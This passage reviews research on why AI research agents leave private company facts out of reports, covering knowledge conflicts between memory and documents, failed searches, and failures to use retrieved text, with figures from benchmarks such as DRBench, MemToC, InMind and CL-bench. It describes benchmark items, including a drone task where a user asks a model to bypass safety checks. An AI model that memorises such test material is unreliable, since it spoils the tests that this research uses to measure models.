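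Later experiments weakened the idea. In 2022, Hung-Ting Chen and colleagues gave models 50 to 100 passages instead of one, and the share of memorised answers fell below 3.6%. In 2024, Jian Xie and colleagues replaced the crude name swaps with fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models followed a single such passage about 96% of the time.

Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap between 47% and 96% to the quality of the false documents. If someone changes only the name in a passage, the other details still fit the original, and the mismatch gives the model a reason to reject the passage. Jeripity Venkata didn't test this directly, but *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) made a closely related comparison on 31 open models, replacing a bare false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the same claim. Every model then gave the false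 answer more often, with a median increase of 19 percentage points.

Other researchers looked for the parts of a model that resolve the conflict. Much of this work concerns *attention heads*, which carry information from one position in the text to another. In 2024, Zhuoran Jin and colleagues identified some heads that mainly pass on remembered facts and others that mainly pass on facts from the context. This suggested that weakening the memory heads could be a simple fix.

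The division of labour is less stable than that. According to Fouilhé and colleagues, Gaotang Li and colleagues found in 2025 that a head can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. Another 2025 study, by Zhongxiang Sun and colleagues, traced the neglect of documents to two faults. Some heads attend to the right passage but fail to carry its content through to the answer, and other layers of the network add too much remembered material. The second fault is close to what people mean by falling back on prior knowledge, but the first would cause the same omission even if remembered material had no influence.

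### What tips the balance

The accounts from 2026 mostly abandon the question of whether models favour context or memory in general, and ask instead which conditions favour each.

Jeripity Venkata tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on 450 factual questions, such as who directed a film. Each question came with one sentence asserting a wrong answer. When the sentence preceded the question, Claude followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. In another version, the model first answered from memory and was given the false sentence in the next turn. The rate then fell to 85.1% for Claude, 84.0% for GPT-5.5 and 53.4% for DeepSeek V3.

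How well known the fact was also mattered once a model had committed itself. For the third of the questions whose subjects had the fewest Wikipedia views, Claude switched to the false answer 95.3% of the time, against 71.7% for the third with the most. GPT-5.5 showed nearly the same difference, while Gemini 2.5 Flash showed hardly any. Part of this effect may be plain ignorance. Without a document, the five models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so on many obscure ones they had no correct answer to defend. (A direct instruction to trust one source had a larger effect than any of this.)

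These results suggest that an agent that drafts its conclusions before opening the files, like the model that had already answered, may resist correction more than an agent that reads first. But the experiment used one-line facts and false documents, and nobody has shown that an early draft has the same effect on a long report.

A document's wording also affects whether a model follows its claim. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, kept a false claim fixed and varied only its stated authority. They described the grass as "definitely purple" in one prompt and called this an unverified rumour in another. The open model Qwen2.5-7B followed the confident version on 90% of prompts and the rumour on 14%.

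They then looked for the cause inside the model. They began with prompts in which the claim was true, and compared the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) for confident and doubtful wording. The average difference gave them a direction that represents authority. Next, they took pairs of prompts with the same false claim and swapped only the component of the activations along that direction. If *h* is the activation for the doubtful prompt, *s* the direction with length 1, and *z* the size of the component along it, the edited activation is

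*h*′ = *h* + (*z*<sub>confident</sub> − *z*<sub>doubtful</sub>) *s*.

They did the reverse for the confident prompt and repeated the swap across eight layers. The swaps reduced the difference in behaviour between the two wordings by 68% in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, while comparable swaps along random directions barely changed it. A complete exchange would have reversed the difference, so the direction accounts for only part of the effect.

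Many earlier studies steered models towards one source by altering their activations, which doesn't establish that models use the same mechanism without intervention. Shih and colleagues instead exchanged values that occur naturally. They also found no single direction that worked for every type of question. A direction learned from questions about colours closed only 9% of the gap on questions about what objects are made of, compared with 57% for a direction learned from the materials questions themselves.

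A claim that a model relies on its memory means little without the exact prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues gave models sentences like "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Larger models tended to answer from memory more often, and 17 of the 31 models did so more often for countries that people write about more. But phrasing had a much larger effect. Qwen3-14B gave the remembered capital in 0% of cases when the prompt used a question-and-answer format, and in 95% when it ended with "Of course, the capital of" followed by the country.

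### When a tool contradicts memory

Agents get most of their information from tool calls, and models may treat a tool's output differently from a passage of text. Two studies of tool output reach different results.

Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, asked seven models each question twice, once allowing only memory and once allowing only tools. They counted a conflict when the two answers differed. GPT-4o had conflicts on 14.1% of questions, and a small Llama model trained for tool use had them on 83.2%. (They give an average of 49.8%, but the seven rates they publish average 39.9%.)

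They then gave each model both of its answers, one from memory and one from the tool, and asked it to decide between them. GPT-4o was wrong in 41.9% of the cases where only the tool was right, and in 41.7% of those where only memory was right, so it made many mistakes but didn't favor either source. Most of the tests were mathematics and exam questions, where "memory" includes working out the answer without a calculator, so the study is only loosely relevant to questions about facts in a file.

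In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test with 542 factual questions. They first asked each model for its best answer without tools, then asked again with a tool result that they knew to be right or wrong. Because they had also scored the model's first answer, they knew in every case which source the model should have trusted.

The models nearly always accepted the tool's result over their own answer. The four instruction-tuned models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, adopted a correct tool result in 86.0% to 93.1% of the cases where their own answer was wrong. When their own answer was right and the tool was wrong, they kept the right answer in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters did slightly better, at 21%. These rates may overstate the models' performance, because the closed-book prompt forced them to guess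 when they might otherwise have declined to answer.

The studies may differ partly because the models saw different information. Cheng and colleagues put the remembered answer in the prompt next to the tool's answer, while Varlamov and colleagues showed only the tool's answer. Memory had little influence on answers about simple facts in the second setup, which is closer to what happens when an agent opens a file.

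When Varlamov and colleagues presented the same value as a retrieved passage instead of a tool result, two of the five models followed it less often. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell by 35 points when the value was wrong and by 25 when it was right. The other three models showed no clear change. Some models may therefore give less weight to a paragraph from a company PDF than to a number from a database, even if both contain the same value.

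### No rival figure in memory

An obvious objection is that none of this applies to John Doe. If the agent opens the PDF and reads that waste fell by 8%, it has no other figure in memory that conflicts with this one.

The experiments on conflict strengthen the objection. Models accept isolated statements most readily when the fact is obscure, and a private figure is very obscure. They also adopt most of what a tool returns, even when it contradicts correct prior knowledge. On this evidence, an agent that reads the 8% figure should accept it.

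In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) describes how her group collected real web evidence for fact-checking claims and compared it with the synthetic documents that most conflict studies use. The real evidence rarely conflicted with the models' memory, and models rejected it less often than the synthetic studies would suggest. Knowledge-conflict research therefore can't explain most missing company facts, because such conflicts are rare in ordinary documents and can't occur over an invented food-waste figure, about which a model has no prior knowledge.

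Defenders of the view can reply that the model's alternative to the private figure is a general statement rather than another figure. It can write "Better traceability can reduce food waste" where the report could have said "our food waste fell by 8% in Q2 2024, which saved $1.2 million". A model that is familiar with the topic can write the general statement from memory, without opening a file. The statement is also true and doesn't contradict the PDF, so nothing prompts the model to choose between them.

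Some evidence supports this reply. Augenstein reports later work in which models checking claims often relied on the context when it conflicted with memory. They relied on memory more often for common-sense questions, where conflicts were fewer. So the absence of a conflict doesn't guarantee that a model will use its documents, and may make memory more influential. But the two kinds of task also differ in other ways. For example, models can often answer common-sense questions correctly without help.

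The broad searches in DRBench, such as "food safety best practices", also seem to come from a model that starts with the general topic. They fit *LiveBrowseComp*'s finding that a large share of queries come from the models' own reasoning. But DRBench criticized those queries as web searches, and *LiveBrowseComp* traced queries on public puzzles. The encyclopedia experiment comes closest to showing that familiarity displaces reading, but it has the problem of the two-level index.

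There is also evidence against the reply in its simple form. GPT-5 recovered more than three times as many of the company facts in DRBench as GPT-4o did, although it presumably knows at least as much about food regulation. If familiarity with a topic were the main cause of neglect, models that know more should leave out more. GPT-5 is probably also better at searching and following instructions, so familiarity may still cause some neglect, but the comparison shows that other abilities can outweigh it.

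No experiment has varied familiarity while holding the private facts fixed. Researchers could keep the Lee's Market files unchanged but replace FSMA 204 with an invented rule that has the same content, and give the agent a document explaining it. If agents then reported the waste figure more often, familiarity with the real rule would be a good explanation for why they had omitted it. If they omitted it just as often, something else would have to be the cause.

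Until someone does this, the view is well supported for public questions whose answers a model may remember. For private facts, only a narrower version is plausible, which is that prior knowledge shapes what the agent looks for and when it decides it has enough, even though it can't supply the missing fact. The evidence for that version is suggestive but indirect.

### When trusting memory is right

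Making agents believe every document would be a bad fix, because files go out of date and tools return the wrong record. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B's memory alone was right on 11.6% of all questions and its tool alone on 8.3%, so always trusting the tool would have made that model less accurate.

Something similar could happen at Lee's Market if a 2024 memo gave January 2026 as the compliance date for FSMA 204. A model trained after Congress postponed enforcement would be right to question the memo, and an agent that faithfully copied the old date into its report would mislead John Doe. The model has no comparable basis for doubting the 8% fall in waste. At most, it could notice that two files disagree or that a figure looks implausible.

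The best response to a conflict between sources is often to report it. Varlamov and colleagues asked two annotators what an assistant should do in 100 such cases, and they generally preferred that it mention the conflict rather than silently pick a side. But none of 120 model responses that repeated a wrong tool result mentioned that the sources conflicted. A reader of such an answer can't tell that the model could have given a different one, which is a risk whichever source the model follows.

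### What should happen if the agent gets the files

Researchers can test this view by putting the relevant files directly into the context. If agents miss company facts because they search only for what they expect, recall of those facts should rise sharply when the agents no longer have to search. Recall should improve most for facts the model wouldn't have thought to look for, probably including the waste figure. It should improve less for the supplier figure, which is in an email that names FSMA 204.

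Putting the files in the context may raise recall without eliminating every omission. The agents in *LiveBrowseComp* used supporting evidence less than a third of the time even after their searches had returned it. If prior knowledge also determines what agents put in the report, some omissions should remain, and they should be most common where a general statement can easily replace the company's own fact. If recall hardly rises, searching from prior knowledge was not the main problem.

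## The view that agents never reach the right document

On this view, agents write generic text because their search failed, not necessarily because they prefer their own knowledge to the files. An agent that leaves out a company fact may have planned badly, sent the wrong query or failed to navigate the applications, so the file never entered its context. It still has to hand in a report, and it has only web pages and general knowledge to write from.

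The argument is stronger because reaching a document takes several steps. To find the food-waste figure, John Doe's agent has to decide to look inside the company, pick the right application, write a query that matches the file, and open it. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, the agent would reach the figure only 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). The 80% is made up to illustrate how an agent can be fairly good at every step and still miss most of the facts.

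Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data*, found a large loss of this kind. They simulated a software company with 39,190 messages, documents and other items. The best agent that had to search for its evidence averaged 32.96 out of 100. When they instead gave models all the material about the relevant product, the best model averaged 76.55. The two scores may come from different models, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much searching lowered performance. Even with all that material, Llama 3.1 405B scored only 18.20, so reaching the documents is not enough for some models.

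### How a plan can lead away from the files

In its detailed planning mode, the agent in *DRBench* divides a question into "investigation areas". For each area, the model lists the information it needs and labels the sources as internal, external or both.

The paper includes a sample plan for a question about trends in grocery retail and how Lee's Market can stay competitive. The plan lists two areas, market trends and competitors, and the model labelled both as external only. The listed needs include consumer preferences, sustainability practices and competitors' strengths. Nothing on the list concerns the chain's own sales or customers, although the researchers had planted six relevant facts in its files.

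The label matters because the program passes it to the next stage, where the model turns each area into tool calls. The prompt at that stage includes an instruction to give internal searches higher priority than web searches. But this instruction only affects the order of the searches the model proposes, so it has no effect if none of them cover the company's files.

A simpler planning mode produces a list of sub-questions. The sample list has eight, for a question about using loyalty programmes to engage customers. Four of them don't mention Lee's Market, such as one on the key features of successful programmes. The other four mention the chain but are requests for advice, such as how it could measure its programme's success. None is about how many members the programme has or what they spend, and an agent could answer all eight from trade articles.

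The scores don't show that planning was the main problem, even though these plans look bad. GPT-4o's recall over all 100 tasks was 13.18% without a plan, 13.42% with sub-questions and 13.31% with investigation areas. On the loyalty question, it found 30% of the reference facts with either kind of plan and 17% without one. On the grocery-trends question, it found 11% with the detailed plan and 19% with no plan. These figures are averages of three runs, and the sample plans may not come from those runs. A bad plan may also do little harm because the model proposes much the same searches without one.

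As a correction, the researchers also had the model check after each round whether its findings came mostly from outside the company and, if so, propose more internal searches. This version had the highest recall of the six versions, but it was still only 15.97%. On a 15-task subset, the gain over the basic agent was 0.9 points, less than the standard error of either score. Giving GPT-5 more rounds of research didn't reliably help either, so running out of rounds can't be the whole explanation.

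### Searching for everything except the rule

*DRBench* reports that no agent retrieved the relevant regulatory content for the traceability question, whichever backbone model it ran on. The agents ran broad web searches, such as "food safety best practices", that never named FSMA 204. The paper attributes the failure to how the agents framed the problem and wrote their queries, rather than to the search engine.

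A simpler description also fits. John Doe's question names the rule, so the agents needed no special insight to search for it, but they replaced that name, the most specific term they had, with more general ones.

The same habit would also make it harder for agents to find information inside the company. The planted email about suppliers mentions FSMA 204, so searching the mailbox for that rule would be the most direct way to learn that 270 vendors comply.

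### The agent in the browser

The GPT-4.1 agent that used a web browser recalled 1.11% of the reference facts, and 6.67% of its claims passed the factuality check. On a 15-task test, an agent would get that recall if it found one of six facts in one task and none in the others.

With GPT-4o, the agent program completes 45.5% of the tasks in WorkArena, a benchmark of office work in web applications. In *DRBench*, however, the agent couldn't escape cycles of repeated clicks by going back or starting again in another application. On the last step, the program allowed the agent only to submit a report, whether or not it had found anything.

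This is strong evidence that agents can fail to reach documents, but weaker evidence about why reports are generic. The browser agent's reports scored 33.07% for quality, while the basic GPT-4o agent's scored 88.23%. The researchers call the browser agent's reports well structured, but these reports were not the polished, generic kind in which missing facts are hard to notice, so an agent that can't reach the documents evidently doesn't always fall back on fluent general knowledge.

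Agents also get stuck in loops when they don't have to operate a browser. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tested them on 2,250 human-written questions about 800 PDF documents. The best agents were as accurate as human searchers but succeeded on largely different questions. They made up for weak planning by running many searches, persisted in unproductive loops, and stayed nearly 20% below the performance of an "oracle" search that always finds the right pages. Models that guessed without seeing any documents were right only 11.2% of the time on average, so remembered answers explain little of the agents' success.

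### Salesforce's diagnosis

*Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces agents' poor company reports to three faults. Agents research some parts of a question thoroughly and barely touch others. Their context overfills with search results and drafts. They also stop early, after collecting a little surface-level evidence. The researchers, who work at Salesforce, designed a system to counter all three faults.

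The system begins with an outline of sub-questions. The model checks the outline for gaps, and a planner groups the sub-questions into research steps. For each step, the planner chooses an agent that searches either the web or internal records, and decides which earlier results the agent will see. For example, one agent can identify a customer's data problems while another lists a product's features, but matching the features to the problems has to wait until both are done. Each agent writes down what it must find out before it starts, and keeps searching until it has found it.

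The model writes and checks the outline before any search. The designers argue that early results would pull the research towards whatever is easy to find, even if it is irrelevant. This matters for private facts because public material on a familiar subject is usually easier to find than a figure in someone's Sent mailbox.

They tested the design on sales briefings about ten customers, with GPT-4.1 as the underlying model. Coverage is the average score, from 1 to 5, on a checklist of 124 questions that a briefing should answer. The last column shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much internal information the briefing uses.

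| Version | Public tool calls | Internal tool calls | Coverage | Internal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 327 | 90 | 4.31 | 0.89 |
| One step at a time, with all earlier results in context | 368 | 112 | 4.10 | 0.85 |
| No stopping criteria | 224 | 64 | 4.02 | 0.84 |
| No check of the outline | 216 | 65 | 3.94 | 0.84 |
| No outline | 198 | 57 | 3.80 | 0.82 |

(The last three rows appear to be cumulative, with each version also lacking the parts removed in the rows above it.)

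Without stopping criteria, the agents made about 30% fewer tool calls and covered less, which supports the diagnosis that agents stop too early. The version that worked one step at a time made more calls than the full system but still covered less, so more searching evidently doesn't help if the results crowd the context.

The last column gives the view less support. The version with no outline made over a third fewer internal tool calls than the full system, but its score for internal information was only slightly lower, at 0.82 compared with 0.89. Stopping early seems to have reduced the briefings' breadth more than the company knowledge in them. However, the score caps the points for each type of internal detail, so the actual loss may be larger.

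Writing an outline first does not by itself solve the problem, since the DRBench agent also wrote its sub-questions before searching, and they were generic. Salesforce's briefings follow a fixed template with sections such as the customer's organisational structure and its past dealings with the company, so a model filling it in has to ask for facts about a particular customer. John Doe's open question does not require the outline to be that specific.

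### Facts that no query resembles

Even a careful searcher can miss a fact if nothing in the question points to it. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in assistants that remember what users tell them. For example, a user mentions a tree-nut allergy and much later asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, so the allergy should change the answer, but the two messages share no words or topic.

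Most memory systems work in two stages. If *M* is everything the system has stored and *q* is the new question, it computes

*M*′ = Retrieve(*M*, *q*), then answer = LLM(*q*, *M*′).

The model's knowledge about almond flour can't affect what the search retrieves, because the model receives only *M*′, which the search has already chosen by similarity.

The InMind benchmark has 125 such pairs of facts and questions. The researchers inserted each fact into a long conversation, continued for another 38 sessions, and then tested the assistant with both a direct question about the fact and the indirect question. They ran six memory systems using GPT-5-mini. The systems recalled the facts up to 100% of the time when asked directly, but the best of them answered only 14.4% of the indirect questions correctly. A basic similarity search did slightly better, at 16.0%.

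When the researchers put the needed fact directly into the context, the same model answered 84.0% of the questions correctly, so it knew enough to make the connection. The direct questions showed that the systems had stored the facts. The failure was in the search, which brought the needed fact to the model in at most 12.0% of the indirect test cases.

One of the six systems let a model plan its own searches for up to fifteen rounds, and it scored no more than 7.2%. Li and colleagues explain this with another example, in which a cat owner asks whether lilies would make a good centrepiece. To find the note about the cat, the agent must recall that lilies are poisonous to cats and then search for "cat" before it has any sign that the user owns one.

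They also tried a profile of the user, at most 200 lines long, which the model updated after every session and always had in its context. With this profile, the model answered 68.8% of the indirect questions correctly. A profile works for one person's circumstances, but a company's files would not fit in 200 lines, and someone would have to guess in advance which facts will matter.

InMind shows how bad this kind of miss can be, but not how common it is. The researchers discarded 700 of 1,000 candidate tasks because the fact and the question were too similar, so the remaining tasks are hard for a search engine by design. The facts about Lee's Market are easier to find. "Food waste" is not close in meaning to "traceability", but the waste figure is in a file called food-safety-regulatory-compliance.pdf, which even a vague search for "food safety" might turn up.

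### Company facts outside the obvious record

The Era by Eon benchmark uses tasks closer to office work, and its best agent answered correctly in 18 of 24 attempts. One question is about the service credit, a kind of discount, that the company owes a customer called Dovewood Analytics. The contract record lists the credit as 0%, but at the end of a recorded call a salesperson promises five percentage points for every month in which the customer opens an urgent support ticket, up to 15. The customer opened such tickets in four months, so the right answer is 15%. An agent has to find the promise among the customer's 23 recorded calls and then apply it to the tickets.

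Gruenbaum and colleagues ran each of their six models in two agent programs, one of which could execute code. Code helped a lot with ordinary calculations over company data. GPT-6 Astra answered 24 of 27 such questions with it and 8 without. Code did not help on the questions with hidden facts, where the model has to know which records matter even if a script can read thousands of them. GPT-6 Astra got 12 of 24 attempts right with code and 13 without.

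Strong agents can find a single remark on a call. There were four questions of that type, and Claude Fable 5.1 answered all of them correctly in every attempt when it ran without code. The agents did far worse when several records looked alike. One question asked which engineer had the most open items on the product roadmap, and the company had both an abandoned roadmap and a live one. Another asked which of several renewal proposals a customer had signed. All the agents together got one of 72 attempts right on these two questions. (The paper's abstract gives the total as 84, but twelve agents with three attempts at each of two questions make 72.)

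The strongest agents also searched less on these two questions than on the other six, averaging 7 to 17 tool calls compared with 17 to 109. This looks like the early stopping that Salesforce's researchers describe, but in much newer models. However, the saved results don't include the agents' answers or the records they opened. Some agents may have seen both roadmaps and chosen the wrong one, which would be a failure of judgement rather than of search.

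### Losing a result between the database and the web

John Doe's agent also has to apply what it learns in one place to another. *Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) isolates this skill with 380 questions that need both a database query and a web search.

The questions come in three forms. In some, the agent needs a database result to guide its web search. For example, it must work out from a news site's visitor records that the country in question is Bhutan, then find a particular ethnic group there. In others, the agent identifies something on the web and uses it to query the database. In the rest, the agent can run the two searches independently, and the correct answer is the only one that appears in both results. The researchers removed questions that a model could answer from memory or with only one of the tools.

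On the 120 hardest questions, with eight attempts at each, GPT-5 succeeded in 43% of attempts when the searches were independent, 20% when the database result had to guide the web search, and 19% when the web result had to guide the database search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 44%, 28% and 13% in the same three conditions. Newer versions of both models have since been released.

In one failed attempt, an agent running on the open model Qwen3.5 correctly identified Malta from the database, lost track of it during the web search, and answered "Schnitzel" when the right answer was "powidl", a plum jam. The researchers found that agents often wrote a broader web query that left out what they had found in the database. The searches that omitted FSMA 204 failed in much the same way.

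Agents sometimes took the right name back to the database but got the calculation wrong, so not every failure here was a failed search. The agents were also inconsistent. GPT-5 solved 54% of the hard questions at least once in eight attempts, but succeeded in only 27% of attempts overall.

### When the bad query comes from prior knowledge

Someone who holds the previous view could accept nearly all of this and suggest that the bad queries came from the model's prior knowledge. In LiveBrowseComp, more than half of the agents' queries originated in the model's own reasoning. If an agent searches for "food safety best practices" because the model associates that phrase with the topic, it fails to reach the right document because it relied on what it already knew. The two views would then describe different stages of the same failure.

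The overlap is only partial. An agent isn't following its prior knowledge when it clicks the same dead button twenty times, or when it finds Malta and then forgets it. In Era by Eon, prior knowledge couldn't have supplied the wrong answers, because the questions require exact values from an invented company.

In InMind, by contrast, agents needed more prior knowledge in their queries, because only someone who knows that lilies are dangerous to cats would think to search for a cat. An agent at Lee's Market likewise has to know that traceability can reduce waste before it has a reason to search for waste figures. Prior knowledge can narrow a search or widen it, so having the model write the query isn't a fault in itself.

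*SynthWorlds* (2025) offers a way to separate these effects. It builds two collections of documents with the same structure, one about real people and places and the other with invented names, and sets matching tasks in both, including one that requires the agent to navigate from page to page. The performance gap between the two collections measures how much familiarity helps.

Researchers could make a similar pair from the Lee's Market files by disguising the rule and the surrounding subject matter and leaving the private facts unchanged. If agents mainly get lost or drop details, they should recall about as many company facts in both versions. They should recall more in the disguised version if familiarity makes them search too narrowly, and fewer if familiarity mostly helps them think of good queries.

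For each missing fact, a researcher could also check the record of the run to see whether any query was likely to return the file, whether the search did return it, and whether the agent opened it. Replacing the agent's queries with ones written by an employee who knows the files would show how many facts the agent missed because of its wording. If the record shows that the agent did open the PDF and read the sentence about food waste, the figure would have been missing even with better queries.

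## The view that agents read the documents but do not use them

On this view, John Doe's agent could have the sentence about food waste in its context and still write a report without the figure, because the model either overlooked the sentence or used it badly.

Researchers can isolate a failure to use documents more easily than a failure to search for them well. They can give a model all the text it needs and make sure the text is new to it, so that neither a bad search nor memory affects the result. If the model still fails, the most likely cause is how it used the text, although a hard task or a strict marking rule can also cause failures, and both turn out to matter. The agents in *LiveBrowseComp* used supporting evidence less than a third of the time after a search had returned it, but their failures are harder to interpret because they were also searching as they worked.

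### A test with nothing to search for

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, built a benchmark called CL-bench to isolate this ability. Experts wrote 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks, and each context contains everything a model needs for its tasks. A context might be the legal system of an invented country, the manual for a new product or a table of experimental data. The average input is about 10,400 tokens and the longest is 65,000. Each context, with its tasks and marking criteria, took experts about 20 hours to write.

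To keep the models from relying on memory, the experts invented material, altered real material (by changing historical events or scientific definitions, for example), or chose subjects too obscure or recent for the models to know well. As a check, the researchers tested GPT-5.1 on 1,000 of the tasks without the contexts, and it solved 0.9%.

With the contexts restored, ten models still solved only 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best, at 23.7%, and DeepSeek V3.2 worst, at 13.2%. The researchers didn't test any people, so nobody knows what a competent reader would score with the same material and reasonable time.

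Models did worst on tasks that required them to work out a pattern from data or run a simulation, solving 11.8% of them on average. On tasks that required finding and applying explicit legal provisions, every model solved more than 29%, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. They did much worse on legal advice, where they had to decide which facts and principles mattered. John Doe's question is closer to a request for advice, since it includes no instruction to look up a waste figure.

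### One missed requirement fails the task

A model can score low on CL-bench even if it took a lot from the context, because it solves a task only if it meets every item on a list of yes-or-no requirements written by experts, 16.6 on average. GPT-5.1 judges the answers. Two other models agreed with its verdicts more than 90% of the time, and human annotators who checked 100 of its assessments found more than 90% of them correct. The judge is also instructed to look for implicit requirements, such as style and logical structure, which probably makes the marking a little harsher.

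One task gives the path of an electron through a magnetic field and asks for the angle at which it entered. GPT-5.2 correctly answered 27.0°, but it failed the task because it didn't explain why it assumed the field ran along a particular axis or state the units of the position data.

If a task counts as solved only when every requirement is met, a model that meets each requirement with probability *p*, independently of the others, will solve a task with *n* requirements with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. A model that met 92% of requirements would therefore solve only about 24% of tasks with 17 requirements (0.92<sup>17</sup> ≈ 0.24).

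In practice the failures aren't independent. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports another run of GPT-5.1 on the benchmark, with less reasoning effort. The model met 76.0% of the individual requirements and solved 22.6% of the tasks. If the failures were independent, it would have solved about 1%, so the missed requirements must be concentrated in certain tasks.

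In Zhong and colleagues' results, only 281 tasks, about a fifth of the failures, failed by a single requirement, and the average failed task missed about five. Their conclusion that most failures were near misses is therefore doubtful. Still, a model that meets three-quarters of the requirements is clearly using the context to some extent, which a score of 23% does not show.

The all-or-nothing rule also applies to the test without contexts, so an answer written from memory could meet half of a task's requirements and still count as a failure. The 0.9% shows that memory can't complete these tasks, but not how much of an ordinary answer comes from memory, because Dou and colleagues give no requirement-level score for that test.

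Zhong and colleagues classified 55.4% of the requirements as local rules about how to answer, such as a prescribed format, order or label. They classified only 22.6% as facts, like those missing from John Doe's report, or other content. Their two classifiers disagreed about the rest. When a task failed by one requirement, that requirement was a local rule 75.3% of the time. In one example, a model has to log anomalies in a stream of events, and the context specifies the exact warning to print whenever an event number is missing. A model that notices the gap but words the warning differently fails, even though it understood the data.

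*ContextGuard* (2026) divides the requirements differently and reports failures in every category, not just formatting. A model without the paper's added checks failed 26.0% of requirements about format and wording, 20.4% of those about conditional rules, and 31.9% of those involving calculation, verification or standards.

CL-bench's headline score is weaker evidence about missing company facts than it first appears, but the local rules resemble the waste figure in that the model had to notice for itself that they applied. Zhong and colleagues could trace 95.5% of the rules to the context, while a reader could infer only 23.3% from the user's question. When they asked the model directly to list the rules, its lists covered 94.4% of those it would be marked on. It could evidently find the rules, but often didn't apply them when nobody had asked for them.

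### Ignored and misused

Dou and colleagues also sorted the failures by type. "Context ignored" means the model neglected something in the material, and "context misused" means it applied the material incorrectly. The last three columns show the percentage of each model's failures that received each label.

| Model | Tasks solved | Context ignored | Context misused | Format error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
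| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 55.3% | 61.5% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 56.0% | 66.0% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | 59.3% | 65.4% | 33.9% |
| o3 | 17.8% | 59.7% | 65.1% | 33.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 17.6% | 58.8% | 65.8% | 36.0% |
| HY 2.0 | 17.2% | 60.3% | 65.6% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 3 Max | 14.1% | 65.1% | 64.3% | 39.6% |
| Doubao 1.6 | 13.4% | 66.3% | 63.0% | 45.8% |
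| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 66.1% | 60.0% | 38.4% |

The percentages in a row add up to more than 100 because one answer can have several faults. For GPT-5.1, "ignored" and "misused" add up to 116.8%, so at least 16.8% of its failures must have both labels, and the overlap could be much larger. The table therefore does not divide failures into 55% that come from neglect and a remainder that comes from something else.

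Out of all tasks, not just the failed ones, the models ignored something in the context in 42% to 57%. That is a lot, but each task has about 17 requirements, and missing one may be enough for the task to be labeled this way. The table doesn't show how much of the context a model ignored.

A drone-delivery task shows how both faults can occur in one answer. The model is given technical documentation for an invented drone fleet. The user wants drone D-998 to make an urgent delivery of hazardous material to Sector 4 in gusting wind, and tells the model to bypass the safety checks with `force_launch_override()`, a function that does not exist in the documentation. The model's instructions require it to refuse unsafe requests and offer a safe alternative built only from documented functions.

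Gemini 3 Pro refused to use the override and correctly explained that the documentation didn't contain it. But the alternative it wrote left out `Safety_request_airspace()`, the call that makes a flight legal. It also never filled in the drone's number or the destination. It met two of the four requirements.

Dou and colleagues attribute this to a failure to retrieve relevant content from the context for a complex task. That does not fully fit the missing safety call, because the model included an error code, ERR-1002, in its explanation, which they treat as a sign that it knew about the airspace requirement. It fits the missing drone number even less, since the number was in the user's own request. The model seems to have had the information but left it out of the part of the answer that needed it. An agent could similarly note the waste figure during research and leave it out of the recommendations.

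### Longer inputs

Every model did worse as the context grew. Most solved roughly 25% to 35% of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens, but only 5% to 10% with contexts over 32,000. GPT-5.1 held up best, at 16.2% on the longest ones. (Dou and colleagues also describe a fall of more than 20 points for Claude Opus 4.5 between inputs below 15,000 tokens and inputs above 120,000. The longest input in the benchmark is 65,000 tokens, so those length labels can't be right.)

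Context length may not be the whole cause. The tasks that require finding patterns in data have the longest inputs, averaging about 16,700 tokens compared with 8,300 for tasks on specialist knowledge, but they are also the hardest for other reasons. The difference between long and short contexts is therefore partly a difference between kinds of task. A better test would add irrelevant text to the same task, so that only the length changes.

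*CL-bench Life* (2026), from the same institutions, found no strong relation between context length and success. Ten models were given 405 tasks based on everyday material such as group chats, personal notes and exercise logs. The contexts averaged 19,400 tokens, and the longest was 170,800. GPT-5.4 did best, solving 19.3% of the tasks, and the average was 13.8%. In group chats the models often lost track of who was who, an error that has little to do with the text's length. In one task, for instance, a model has to follow a book club's changing plans for a dinner and work out the final date and who will attend.

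John Doe's files are short, probably less than 10,000 tokens in total. If an agent had only those files in its context and still missed the waste figure, length would be a poor explanation. But a real agent's context also fills up with web pages and its own notes, so the file with the waste figure may be a small part of what the model is reading.

### The date that Llama left out

In the personalisation task in *DRBench*, Llama 3.1 405B had clearly obtained the company fact that 85% of transactions were linked to loyalty accounts, but the judge scored its claim 0 because it left out "as of Q2 2024". GPT-5's claim included the date and scored 1.

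*DRBench* suggests that GPT-5 may be better at extracting fine details. It argues that a model has to attach each number it finds to the right period or business condition, and that weaker models often repeat the number alone, producing a result that looks plausible but is incomplete.

This is a reasonable standard for a business report. But the zero is misleading as evidence that Llama did not use the file, because the model had found the right figure and connected it to the right company and subject.

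For another fact in the same task, Llama reported that 45% of online customers used personalised recommendations and that their average order value rose by 25%. It again gave no date, but the judge scored this claim 1 because the reference fact has no date. Llama treated the two facts in much the same way, so its score depended on how the benchmark's creators had worded them.

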